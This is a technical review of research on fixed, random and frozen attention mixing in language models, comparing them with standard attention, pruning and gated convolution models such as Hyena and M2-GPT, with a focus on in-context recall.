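Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested two kinds of random attention that are easy to confuse. Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values throughout training. Its queries and keys still come from the current text, so its mixing weights still depend on the input. In MixiT, the mixing matrix itself is random, fixed and the same for every text:

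$$I + W - \bar{W}$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes on each token's own vector, $W$ holds small random numbers, and subtracting their averages $\bar{W}$ makes the weights add up to one. Everything else in both models trains normally. Dong and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each model and task.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
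| Addition modulo 599 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Log perplexity, WikiText-103 | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Log perplexity, FineWeb-edu | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

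The tasks that models can still do with random fixed attention weights don't require searching for a token whose position varies. In the addition task, each digit is always in the same place, so a fixed matrix gives each position a predictable mixture of digits that the feedforward layers can learn to separate. The sentiment of a review depends mostly on which words it contains. More heads help on some of these tasks because each head's own random matrix gives the feedforward layers another mixture. Accuracy on the parentheses task rose from 77.9% with four heads to 91.8% with 256.

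The retrieval task presents up to 30 random key-value pairs and then one of the keys. Since the number of pairs varies, picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time. MixiT scored 11.2%, so it learned nothing useful about which value belongs to the key.

Frozen-QK does nearly as well as the standard transformer on the same task, so the query and key matrices don't have to be learned. The rest of the network can learn to produce vectors that match each other after a random projection. In one trained model, Dong and colleagues found a first-layer head in which each token attends to the previous one, and a second-layer head that uses this information to find the right value, a pair known as an induction head. MixiT can't form one because its attention weights don't depend on the text.

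On ordinary text, Frozen-QK's loss is 0.11 to 0.29 nats higher than the standard transformer's. MixiT's is 0.95 to 1.03 nats higher, so its perplexity is 2.6 to 2.8 times as high. These models used only 256 tokens of context. At that length, the learned fixed patterns of Xue and colleagues had 1.6 to 1.7 times the perplexity of standard attention. The data and model sizes differ, but the order agrees with the earlier Synthesizer results, where learned fixed weights came much closer to attention than untrained random weights did.

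Frozen-QK also processed 24% more training examples per second than the standard model, and MixiT 32% more. Given equal training time, Frozen-QK might close some of the 0.11-nat gap on FineWeb-edu, but the comparison used equal numbers of training steps.

### How many layers need standard attention?

Xue and colleagues then built hybrids, with standard attention in the even-numbered layers and a simpler mechanism in the odd-numbered ones. Nearly all the damage disappeared:

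| Odd-numbered layers | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed pattern, from a stored passage | 38.5 | 20.3% |
| Weights from raw word vectors | 38.7 | 23.8% |
| Fixed pattern, from random vectors | 39.3 | 22.0% |
| Approximate attention | 39.4 | 23.7% |
| One score per token | 39.4 | 23.8% |
| No token mixing | 45.8 | 20.8% |

Even the variant that had failed to train now matched standard attention. The differences of about one point in LAMBADA accuracy are within the noise, since each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the hybrids that appear to beat the transformer probably don't. The stored-passage hybrid had the best WikiText perplexity of the hybrids but did much worse than standard attention on LAMBADA, with a perplexity of 355 against 134.

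The models in the fixed-pattern and no-mixing rows both have 12 standard attention layers, but the one whose other layers mix tokens with a fixed pattern has 14% lower perplexity. Their LAMBADA scores are close. Fixed mixing in half the layers therefore helps with general prediction, but the 12 attention layers do nearly all the retrieval from earlier text.

Xue and colleagues also deleted the odd-numbered layers from the trained hybrids. Perplexity rose to at least 20,000, and multiple-choice accuracy fell to chance. The researchers take this as evidence that the simple layers contribute to the result. The trained models did rely on those layers, but most networks would break if they lost half their layers without retraining. A 12-layer transformer trained from scratch would be a more informative comparison.

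The position of the standard attention layers makes little difference. The team tried nine layouts of the 24-layer model, such as attention in the lower half, the upper half or the outer layers. WikiText perplexity stayed around 40 in most of them, including one with attention in only six layers, every fourth one.

Fewer standard layers than that were not enough. When only the last layer, or only the first and last, used standard attention and the rest used random fixed patterns, most scores were still comparable to the standard model's, but LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. A model can therefore score well on average after losing the ability to recall. With the one-score-per-token mechanism, a single standard layer at the end was not enough even for ordinary prediction, and perplexity exceeded 400.

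Xue and colleagues suggest that standard layers act as a normalizer that keeps the scores in the other layers small. This fits the unstable variant, whose largest scores fell from above 1,000 to below 10 in the hybrid. It explains fixed patterns less convincingly, because they trained without trouble on their own but performed worse. A simpler explanation is that the model needs a few layers that can look things up, while the other layers can prepare their inputs and use their results.

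Research on other hybrids supports this division of labor. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in language models combining softmax and linear attention, the softmax layers perform the lookup, while the linear layers help build the query that determines what to look up. *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) likewise reports that hybrids recall better than pure state-space models.

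### Freezing heads in a trained model

Another way to measure how much a transformer uses its attention is to train it normally and then fix its attention weights. Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) did this in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* with BERT and two similar models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's mixing matrix over many texts and used the average for every input, then trained a small classifier on the output of the otherwise unchanged model. Fixing every head lowered performance on six tasks by 8% on average, with larger drops for the better models. Fixing half the heads barely lowered it.

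Some of those tasks need little token mixing, however. When Hassid and colleagues restricted every head in the base-size RoBERTa so that each token attended only to itself, the model still scored 0.87 on labeling parts of speech, against 0.93 with attention intact. The damage was much greater on filling in hidden words, where log perplexity rose by about 1 to 1.5. They attribute this to the models being specialized in that task, because ELECTRA, which was trained on a different objective, lost only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at the task to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall. The larger drop could equally mean that predicting words depends more on attention than classification does.

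Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, applied the idea to next-token models and let them keep training afterward. Their method, Selective Attention Freezing, works as follows in a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads:

1. Train an ordinary transformer for half of the planned run.
2. Feed it 32 texts of 4,096 tokens and record every head's mixing matrix for each.
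3. Calculate how much each head's matrix varies from text to text, and choose the quarter of the heads (36) that vary least.
4. Replace each chosen head's weights with its average over the 32 texts.
5. Continue training. The frozen heads' value and output matrices keep learning, but their mixing weights don't.

For 4,096 tokens, one triangular matrix has 8.4 million entries. Li and colleagues store two lists of 4,096 numbers instead, one for each earlier token's absolute position ($\alpha$) and one for its distance ($\rho$). The weight on token $j$ at position $i$ is

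$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha_j + \rho_{i-j}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\alpha_k + \rho_{i-k}}}$$

If $\alpha$ were zero, the weights would depend only on distance, apart from the scaling that makes each row add up to one. The $\alpha$ term lets a head favor a particular position, such as the start of the text. The method skips heads whose average doesn't fit this form closely. Using the compact form instead of the full average changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%. Training the two lists improved perplexity by only 0.01% and made each step 12% slower.

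The low-variance heads were mostly in the first four layers and spread their weight widely. They put 19% of their weight on the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for the other heads in the same layers. A head that looks up specific items would have a high variance because its weights change with the text, so choosing low-variance heads to freeze tends to exclude lookup heads. Freezing randomly chosen heads in the same layers raised perplexity by nearly twice as much.

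### A small cost and a small gain

The cost rises faster than the number of frozen heads. For the 124-million-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context, after the same number of training tokens:

| Heads frozen | Increase in perplexity | Speed of later training steps | Peak memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18% | 1.016 times | 1.1% |
| 25% | 0.77% | 1.056 times | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.49% | 1.119 times | 3.0% |

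The 10% figure comes from one training run, and the others are averages of three. Freezing a quarter of the heads did less harm at longer contexts, making the model 0.58% worse at 8,192 tokens and 0.45% worse at 16,384, but the speedup also shrank. A model with about one billion parameters and 8,192 tokens of context did 0.51% worse and trained 1.068 times as fast on four graphics cards.

The gain is modest because a frozen head skips only the queries, keys, scores and softmax, and still has to average up to 4,096 value vectors at each position. The baseline also uses FlashAttention, which already removes most of the memory traffic. The speedup applies only to the second half of training, so Li and colleagues estimate a total saving of 3.2% for the larger model.

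Freezing attention heads doesn't speed up training enough to make up for the loss in quality. When small models with and without frozen heads trained for the same length of time, the one with frozen heads processed more tokens but ended with 0.46% higher perplexity. Freezing is more useful for processing long prompts, where the small model with 16,384 tokens of context ran 1.09 to 1.12 times as fast with a quarter of its heads frozen.

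The model needs to keep training after the replacement. Performance worsened by about 0.7% when the freeze came between 25% and 60% of the way through training, but by 8.2% when it came at the very end. When Li and colleagues froze heads in the finished model Qwen3-4B without further training, average accuracy on five tests fell by 0.4 points with 10% of heads frozen, 1.8 with 20% and 4.8 with 30%. With 30% frozen, accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.5% to 73.1%, so the damage does show up on multiple-choice tests when the model is good at them.

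### Freezing compared with pruning

If a head matters so little, the obvious alternative is to delete it. Pruning saves more computation than freezing because it also removes the head's values and its averaging step. Li and colleagues compared the two in a separate set of runs, three for each setting. The table shows the increase in perplexity over ordinary attention:

| | Same tokens, 25% of heads | Same tokens, 50% | Same time, 25% | Same time, 50% |
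|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze low-variance heads | 0.66% | 2.50% | 0.46% | 1.91% |
| Prune the same heads | 0.81% | 3.03% | 0.11% | 0.98% |
| Freeze random heads | 1.28% | 3.63% | 1.24% | 2.78% |

Freezing a head works slightly better than pruning it when both models train on the same number of tokens, but pruning works better when they train for the same amount of time, because the pruned model is faster and gets through more text.

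Pruning also works better when the heads are chosen specifically for it. A standard method measures how sensitive the loss is to scaling each head's output, then removes the heads with the least effect. In runs that made the change later in training, pruning this way gave a perplexity of 22.87 after equal tokens, compared with 22.92 for freezing and 22.56 for ordinary attention. It also beat freezing after equal time. In the billion-parameter model, freezing was ahead by a similarly small margin (12.51 against 12.53), but that comparison used only one pretraining run per method.

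The frozen models did surprisingly better than the others on one test. Li and colleagues trained several models further to find values paired with earlier keys in 512-token sequences with eight pairs, then tested them on sequences of the same length with 64 pairs. The model with a quarter of its heads frozen got 54% right, compared with 26% for ordinary attention and 27% to 29% for the two kinds of pruning. The results varied a lot between runs, but the frozen model beat both pruned ones in all three.

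It is unclear why freezing helps here. Freezing heads in a model that had already learned the task didn't consistently give the same advantage, and with eight pairs in longer sequences the pruned models did slightly better. Still, the result shows that freezing a quarter of the heads need not harm recall.

### Where the three studies agree

The models differ in size, data and context length, but their results are consistent, and most of the rise in perplexity comes from removing the last few layers of text-dependent mixing. Li and colleagues found that fixing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by less than 1% and fixing half raised it by about 2.5%. Xue and colleagues found a rise of 1% to 3% with fixed patterns in half the layers and roughly 5% with them in three quarters. With fixed patterns in every layer, perplexity more than doubled, and it rose even more in the MixiT models of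 Dong and colleagues, whose random weights are never trained.

The studies also agree that a language model can manage without learned query and key matrices, an exact softmax, or text-dependent weights in most of its heads. But it needs at least a few layers that compare each token, in its context, with earlier tokens in theirs. Without these layers, it can still add numbers and judge the tone of a review, but it fails at retrieval and on LAMBADA.

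It is less clear whether fixed mixing is worth keeping alongside those layers. The hybrids of Xue and colleagues predicted text clearly better when the other layers used fixed patterns than when those layers had no token mixing. But freezing heads halfway through training was barely better than deleting them, and it was worse after accounting for the faster steps that deletion allows.

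## Why do models with fixed weights struggle to look things up in the context?

Models with fixed mixing weights fail when the answer is in the preceding text but its position varies from one text to the next.

### A lookup with attention

Take two short texts in which each name comes with a number and one name then appears again:

- Ann 4 Bob 7 Cal 2 Bob
- Bob 7 Ann 4 Cal 2 Bob

The natural next token is 7 in both. It stands three places before the last token in the first text and five places before it in the second. A transformer can find it with two attention layers:

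1. In the first layer, each token attends to the one just before it and adds that token's identity to its own vector. The vector at "7" now also contains the information "comes after Bob".
2. In the second layer, the query at the last token matches any key that contains "comes after Bob". The layer copies the value from that position, and the model predicts 7.

Suppose a match gets a score of 4 and every other position a score of 0. The softmax then gives the matching position a weight of $e^4/(e^4+6) = 0.90$ and each of the other six a weight of 0.017:

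| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Ann | 4 | Bob | 7 | Cal | 2 | Bob |
| Weights at the last token | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Second text | Bob | 7 | Ann | 4 | Cal | 2 | Bob |
| Weights at the last token | 0.017 | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The head in the second layer is an induction head, which continues a sequence of the form A B ... A with B, whatever A and B are and however far apart the two A's are. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* credits Olsson and colleagues with finding these heads in language models in 2022. To study how transformers acquire this kind of skill, it tests Pythia, a family of open transformers with copies saved throughout training, on tasks such as continuing a repeated string of digits. The probability of the right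 token stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. When the researchers put the attention patterns of 16 heads from the copy after the jump into the copy before it, leaving all other weights unchanged, the earlier copy showed most of the improvement.

Transformers therefore have to learn to look things up, and small ones sometimes fail to. On the digit task, some of the smallest Pythia models never succeeded, while all ten training runs succeeded at 160 million parameters, as did all ten at 410 million.

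### The same lookup with fixed weights

A fixed matrix can do the first step as well as attention can, because "the token just before" is always one place back. It has trouble with the second step because its row 7 contains the same seven weights for both texts. If that row puts all its weight on position 4, it picks up the 7 in the first text and the 4 in the second.

It could instead weight the three positions that hold numbers equally. The last token then receives a blend of "4 after Ann", "7 after Bob" and "2 after Cal". This blend is the same for both texts, and would also be the same if the last name were Ann. The blend still contains the answer, and the channel mixing that follows also has the current token, so in principle it can pick out Bob's number.

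Whether it can do so in practice depends on the width of the vector. Suppose the earlier layers give each name-number pair its own random direction in a vector with $d$ channels. Two random directions of length one overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 64 channels, each unwanted pair adds an error of about 1/8 to the reading of the wanted pair, which has strength 1. The total error grows as the square root of the number of unwanted pairs, so two of them produce a harmless error of about 0.18, while 63 produce an error of about 1, as large as the signal. To keep the answer readable, the vector has to get wider as the number of pairs grows.

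The layer could also read the positions with separate heads, one for position 2, another for position 4, and so on. The channel mixing can then compare each name with the current one before choosing a number. But this needs a head and a share of the channels for every place where a pair might appear, so the required width again grows with the context length.

Attention avoids this problem because it compares tokens before it mixes them, and the unwanted pairs hardly enter the last token's vector at all.

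### Copying from a constant distance

Some tests that look like lookups are easy for fixed weights. In the text "Ann 4 Bob 7 Ann 4 Bob", a block of four tokens repeats. At every position in the second copy, the next token is the one three places back, so a Toeplitz mixer needs only one large weight, $t_3$. If a comma separates the copies, the correct token is four places back and the same weight always selects the token after it, while an induction head still finds the match.

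Badger and Roland's copying test also used the same distance between the passage and its copy in every example. It shows that a Toeplitz mixer can copy a long passage intact, but not whether the model can find information in the context. Varying the distance at random would make it a test of recall.

### Recall in ordinary text

Researchers often test recall with a synthetic task called associative recall, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to give that key's value. By 2023, attention-free models such as Hyena had solved this task perfectly, but they still predicted real text less well than transformers. To find out why, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, and then separated the tokens that seemed to require recall from the rest.

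They counted a token as requiring recall if it completed a two-token sequence that had already appeared in the same passage but at most 1,250 times in the training data. The second condition excludes common phrases that a model could simply have memorized. About 6.4% of tokens qualified. The table shows perplexities for some of the models:

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
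|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 125M | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena (convolutions and gates) | 158M | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV (recurrent, with gates) | 169M | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| Long convolution without gates | 128M | 16.98 | 25.62 | 16.46 |

The ungated convolution in the bottom row is the closest to a Toeplitz mixer, since its weights depend only on distance. The transformer predicts recall tokens far more easily than other tokens, because the answer appears earlier in the context. The convolution does worse on recall tokens than on the rest, because they are rare combinations, and a model that can't find the earlier occurrence can't rely much on what it learned in training either.

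Recall tokens accounted for an average of 82% of the gap between the gated models and the transformers, ranging from 58% to 100%. For the ungated convolution, they accounted for only 40% to 44% of a much larger gap. Gating therefore seems to make up for most of what fixed weights lack on other tokens but to leave recall poor.

Adding parameters helped little. A Hyena model with 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 3.43 on recall tokens, worse than the 2.41 of a transformer with 73 million. The Hyena model was also behind an equally large transformer on other tokens, so recall tokens accounted for only 40% of the gap between those two. The gap on recall tokens was much larger for rare pairs. At about 360 million parameters, Hyena's perplexity was 1.85 points higher than the transformer's on all recall tokens and 12 points higher on those that complete a pair seen only once in training.

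Arora and colleagues give the example of a passage about a computer game called SubSpace. A transformer and a Hyena model of about the same size both completed the game's name when it had appeared shortly before, but only the transformer did so after a gap of more than 1,000 tokens.

The strongest evidence that recall is the cause comes from an experiment on BaseConv, a simplified gated convolution model with 354 million parameters. Researchers added attention in three layers and applied it only at tokens that had already occurred in the passage. Perplexity on recall tokens fell from 5.98 to 2.35, close to the 1.98 of a transformer of similar size. Overall perplexity fell from 11.01 to 9.54, compared with the transformer's 9.44. When the same three layers applied attention at randomly chosen tokens instead, perplexity on recall tokens was 6.17, no better than without attention.

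### How large a model needs to be

The older synthetic test missed this weakness because it had a single question, always in the same place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a version that asks many questions per text:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The right answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The distance between a question and its answer varies. The vocabulary had 8,192 tokens, more than the number of channels in any model tested on it.

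They proved that attention can solve this task with a constant number of layers and a number of parameters that doesn't depend on the length of the text. For gated convolutions, they analyzed BaseConv, whose layer computes

$$y = (uW + b_1) \odot (h * u + b_2)$$

where $u$ holds the token vectors, $h$ is a set of fixed weights by distance, and the bias terms $b_1$ and $b_2$ are also fixed. The product lets the layer compare two tokens, which a masked mixer's token mixing can't do. But the fixed weights $h$ determine which earlier tokens enter the comparison. A channel that picks out the token ten places back can test for a match ten places back and no others. With only a few layers, covering every possible distance takes about as many channels as there are distances.

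A deep model can do better by searching in stages. Arora and colleagues proved that a BaseConv model can solve the task with a parallel form of binary search over blocks of the text, using a number of layers that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the text's length. They consider even this depth undesirable in practice.

This theorem only establishes that a solution exists, and that solution needs few channels because it uses more layers. It doesn't show that a gated convolution's width must grow with the length of the text, although their introduction cites it as showing that. They did prove a minimum for gated recurrent models, which compress the earlier text into a running summary. At small widths, the number of bits in the summary must grow in proportion to the length of the text, because the summary has to hold every pair that a later question might ask about.

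The evidence that gated convolutions need more width comes from two-layer models. Arora and colleagues trained them on 100,000 sequences of 64 to 512 tokens and kept the best of four learning rates for each model. Attention solved the task at every length with 64 channels. The gated convolutions needed at least as many channels as the sequence had tokens to exceed 90% accuracy, so at 512 tokens they needed at least eight times the 64 channels that attention used.

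A comparison of two already trained models, each with 7 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. On sequences of 1,024 tokens containing 16 to 256 pairs, RWKV got steadily worse as the number of pairs grew, while the transformer Llama 2 did not. This is weaker evidence than the controlled runs because the two models had different training data.

Ungated models with fixed weights should do even worse, and the available test supports this. In Dong and colleagues' retrieval task, MixiT's accuracy fell quickly as the list of pairs got longer, while models with text-dependent weights stayed much more accurate. They explain that a layer with fixed weights is linear in its input, and that matching one token against another is not a linear operation.

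### A task that fixed weights learn faster

Fixed weights have an advantage when the right pattern is the same for every text. In one synthetic task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, each text has 16 random bits followed by 16 more. Each of the later bits is 1 if an odd number of three particular earlier bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The choice of three differs between output positions but stays the same throughout a training run.

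The hard part for a transformer is finding the three positions, and the rest of the task is easy once it has found them. It can't set a mixing weight directly, so it has to adjust its query and key matrices until the position signals produce the right scores. Its loss stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly each time it learned the pattern for another output bit. When the researchers added the correct pattern to the attention scores by hand, the model learned the task almost at once.

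MLP-Mixer has a separate weight for each pair of positions, so training can directly increase the weights the task needs. It learned the task about ten times as fast as the transformer. When the task used 32 bits instead of 16, MLP-Mixer made some progress and no other architecture did, including the transformer, Mamba and RWKV.

The other task used cellular automata. Each text describes a row of colored cells that changes in steps, where a rule determines each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. MLP-Mixer did worse than the transformer, and the researchers attribute this to the model having to learn the three-cell pattern separately for every position.

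The model probably also struggles because, in the main version of the task, it has to work out from the earlier steps which of 256 possible rules the text uses. One way to do that is to find an earlier place with the same three colors and check what color followed, which is a lookup. The experiment doesn't separate the two reasons, but testing a Toeplitz mixer could. The three cells are always the same distance back, so the mixer would need only three weights to express the pattern, and any remaining gap would have to come from inferring the rule.

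The first task therefore shows that attention can be an inefficient way to learn a fixed pattern of positions. It provides little evidence about recall, and the researchers caution that induction heads may behave differently from the patterns they studied.

### Learning from examples without attention

The best counterevidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) found that plain feedforward networks and mixers can do this, at least on synthetic data, although many researchers have attributed the ability to attention.

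In their regression task, each input contains a series of examples $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is a list of eight numbers and $y_i = x_i \cdot \beta$ plus some noise. The hidden weights $\beta$ are new for every input. The model must predict $y$ for one more $x$. With enough training compute, feedforward networks, mixers and transformers all came close to the best possible error. But with more than 26 examples, plain feedforward networks did no better than always guessing zero, while mixers stayed near the best possible error even with very long lists of examples.

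This result is less surprising given what the task requires. Tong and Pehlevan compare their models with the standard optimal solution, ridge regression, which estimates the weights as

$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X + n\sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ has one example per row, $n$ is the length of each $x$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Both $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ are sums over all the examples, each counted equally, so a fixed mixing matrix with equal weights is well suited to computing them.

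Tong and Pehlevan's classification task is closer to a lookup. The model receives eight labelled points, then a ninth from the same cluster as some of them, and has to give the right label. All three kinds of model reached nearly zero loss. Tong and Pehlevan also trained a feedforward network to judge whether two symbols are the same, using half of the symbols in a set, and tested it on the other half. It was nearly perfect when the set had more than about 4,000 symbols. Feedforward networks can therefore learn to compare tokens that were not in their training data, and comparing tokens is the basic operation in any lookup.

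But the classification inputs had a rigid layout: each label came right after its point, the question always came last, and the eight points belonged to only two clusters. With so few places to check, a network can keep positions apart by using separate weights for each one, which takes many weights only when there are many places. The setup also resembles the older recall test with one question in a fixed place, which Hyena passed too.

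Tong and Pehlevan tested no language data, and they say it is unclear how such networks would compare with transformers on real tasks at scale. Results on text suggest that the finding only partly carries over to language. A sentiment, topic or writing style is spread over many words, so a fixed blend can capture it, as it did in the review task of Dong and colleagues. A name, fact or definition sits in one place among hundreds or thousands, and a model often needs several of them in one passage. The ungated convolution of Arora and colleagues did badly on these, and so did Badger and Roland's Toeplitz mixer when it had to extract facts from web pages.

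### Does this explain why the gap widens with context?

Badger's masked mixers outperformed transformers on short contexts but fell behind at 512 tokens and beyond. Poor recall would produce this pattern, because a longer context contains more answers to find and more places where each might be.

Poor recall could also account for the mixer's whole gap, which was roughly 0.05 nats at 512 tokens. If 6.4% of tokens depend on recall, as in the Pile, a model that is 0.8 nats worse on those tokens is about 0.05 nats worse overall. In the comparison above, Hyena was 0.84 nats worse on them, and the ungated convolution was 2.5 nats worse, which by itself would add 0.16 nats to the overall loss. However, Badger used different data and shorter passages, which contain fewer repeats.

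Arora and colleagues found that most repeated pairs in the Pile occur within 100 tokens of each other, with a long tail of more distant ones. A model with poor recall should therefore already do somewhat worse at a context of 128 tokens. The mixer was still ahead at that length, presumably because its faster steps and greater width more than made up for its poor recall. The longer context also gives each of the mixer's weights less training, so poor recall may not be the only reason the gap widened.

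Badger proposed that attention helps by discarding information, but his later tests gave this explanation little support. A more basic problem is that a fixed matrix can also discard information, by setting most of its weights to zero, but it can't choose which tokens to discard based on the text. Keeping more of the input doesn't solve that problem. Badger and Roland's Toeplitz mixer retained more than Hyena did but scored lower on LAMBADA.

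The recall account also predicts that errors will fall on rare pairs that have already appeared in the passage, and Arora and colleagues found them there. The idea that models discard information does not predict this.

Still, recall by this measure explains less than half of the deficit of a model without gates, such as a masked mixer. Some of the rest may be looser recall, since the measure counts only exact repeats. It misses, for example, a passage in which someone can't afford an iPhone and buys an Android phone instead, and the model has to predict that it was "cheaper". But Hyena, whose recall is also poor, matched the transformer on the remaining tokens, so a good part of what ungated models lose there probably comes from the missing gates. Splitting a masked mixer's loss into recall tokens and other tokens at 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens of context would show how much each contributes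 as the context grows.

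## Do the attention-free models that keep up bring input-dependent mixing back?

Masked mixers match transformers only on short contexts, where their speed lets them be wider. The attention-free models that match transformers of similar size on ordinary text all let the text change the mixing weights, though to different degrees:

| Token mixer | What determines the weight of earlier token $j$ at position $i$ |
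|---|---|
| Masked or Toeplitz mixer | The two positions alone |
| One gate, as in gMLP | The positions and the token at $i$ |
| Hyena | The distances and all the tokens from $j$ to $i$ |
| HyperMixer | A second network that reads the text |
| RWKV | The distance, a score for token $j$ and a gate from token $i$ |
| Mamba | The match between $i$ and $j$, and how much the tokens after $j$ erase |
| Attention | The match between $i$ and $j$, relative to the other earlier tokens |

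### Repeating the gate

A single gate can't favor one earlier token over another because of its content. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, get around this by alternating gates with long convolutions. Their layer computes several linear projections of each token vector, called $v, x^1, \dots, x^N$, and then repeats two operations $N$ times:

$$z^1 = v, \qquad z^{n+1}_i = x^n_i \sum_{j \le i} h^n_{i-j}\, z^n_j, \qquad y = z^{N+1}$$

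The sum is Toeplitz mixing, with one weight $h^n_k$ for each distance $k$. A small feedforward network produces these weights, as in the Toeplitz Neural Network, and they are the same for every text. The factor $x^n_i$ is the gate.

With $N = 1$ this is a gMLP-style unit with Toeplitz weights. With $N = 2$ the layer can already look things up. Take the text "Ann 4 Bob 7 Bob", where the natural next token is 7, and give the names and numbers these invented four-channel codes:

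- Ann: $(1, 1, -1, -1)$
- Bob: $(1, -1, 1, -1)$
- 4: $(1, 1, 1, 1)$
- 7: $(-1, -1, 1, 1)$

Suppose that $v$ and $x^2$ contain a token's code if it is a name and zeros otherwise, while $x^1$ contains the code if the token is a number. Let $h^1$ pass on only the previous token, and let $h^2$ give every position up to the current one a weight of 1. The layer then works as follows:

1. The first convolution moves each name forward one place, so the position of "4" holds Ann's code and the position of "7" holds Bob's.
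2. Multiplying by $x^1$ gives $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ at "4" and $(-1, 1, 1, -1)$ at "7". The other positions become zero.
3. The second convolution adds these up. At the last token the sum is $(0, 2, 0, -2)$.
4. Multiplying by the last token's code, Bob's, gives $(0, -2, 0, 2)$.

The dot product of this result with the code for 7 is 4, and with the code for 4 it is 0. If the last word were Ann, step 4 would give $(0, 2, 0, 2)$, which matches 4 and not 7. This works because Bob's code contains only 1 and −1, so multiplying by it twice cancels it and leaves the number.

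The lookup works wherever the pairs are, which is impossible with a single fixed matrix. But the sum in step 3 stores every pair in the same four channels, so each extra pair adds interference. This fits the earlier finding that Hyena needs far more width than attention for recall.

One can also write the layer as a single mixing matrix. If $S_n$ is the Toeplitz matrix of the weights $h^n$, and $D_n$ has the values of $x^n$ along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

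$$y = D_N S_N \cdots D_2 S_2 D_1 S_1\, v$$

For $N = 2$, the weight on token $j$ at position $i$ is $x^2_i \sum_{k=j}^{i} h^2_{i-k}\, x^1_k\, h^1_{k-j}$. In the example, the last row of the second channel's matrix is $(-1, 0, 1, 0, 0)$ when the text ends in "Bob" and $(1, 0, -1, 0, 0)$ when it ends in "Ann". The matrix changes with the text because the gates do, even though the convolutions are fixed. The program never builds this matrix, because it can apply the factors one at a time with Fourier transforms.

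### Hyena and M2-GPT on the Pile

Fu, Arora and colleagues (2023) removed the feedforward layers as well as attention in *Monarch Mixer*. Their language model, M2-GPT, has only gated long convolutions, so most of its nonlinearity has to come from multiplying signals from the tokens together.

It also replaces the Fourier transform with Monarch matrices, products of block-diagonal matrices with the entries reordered in between. For 65,536 positions, two such factors have 34 million weights, compared with 4.3 billion in a full matrix. A Fourier transform needs even fewer operations, but on an RTX 4090 it reached only 3% of the card's peak arithmetic speed, while the Monarch version reached 41%.

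Fu and colleagues list these perplexities on the Pile after training on 5, 10 and 15 billion tokens:

| Model | Parameters | 5 billion | 10 billion | 15 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 125M | 13.3 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Hyena | 155M | 13.1 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| M2-GPT | 145M | 12.9 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| Transformer | 355M | 11.4 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Hyena | 360M | 11.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 |
| M2-GPT | 360M | 11.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 |

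These models clearly keep up, but the table doesn't show that they are better. At the smaller size, Hyena has 24% more parameters than the transformer and M2-GPT has 16% more. At the larger size, where the parameter counts are nearly equal, M2-GPT's lead shrinks from 0.036 nats to 0.011 as the training data triples, and Hyena goes from slightly ahead to slightly behind. The perplexities are rounded to one decimal, so a reported difference of 0.1 could be close to zero.

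Poli and colleagues emphasize that Hyena reached this quality with about 20% less computation. By their count, on texts of about 2,000 tokens, the larger model used 18% fewer operations and the smaller one practically the same number. Training was probably no faster, because in their timings a Hyena layer became faster than FlashAttention only somewhere between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens.

### Weights from a second network

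HyperMixer brings input-dependent mixing back more directly. Mai, Pannatier and colleagues (2022) argue in *HyperMixer* that MLP-Mixer's static token mixing is too far removed from what language understanding requires. They keep its small network across positions but generate that network's weights from the text with a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs are the weights of another network.

On language understanding, HyperMixer did better than other MLP-based models and about as well as transformers, with less processing time, training data and tuning. These results are weak evidence about next-token prediction, where the mixing weights at each position could use only the text so far.

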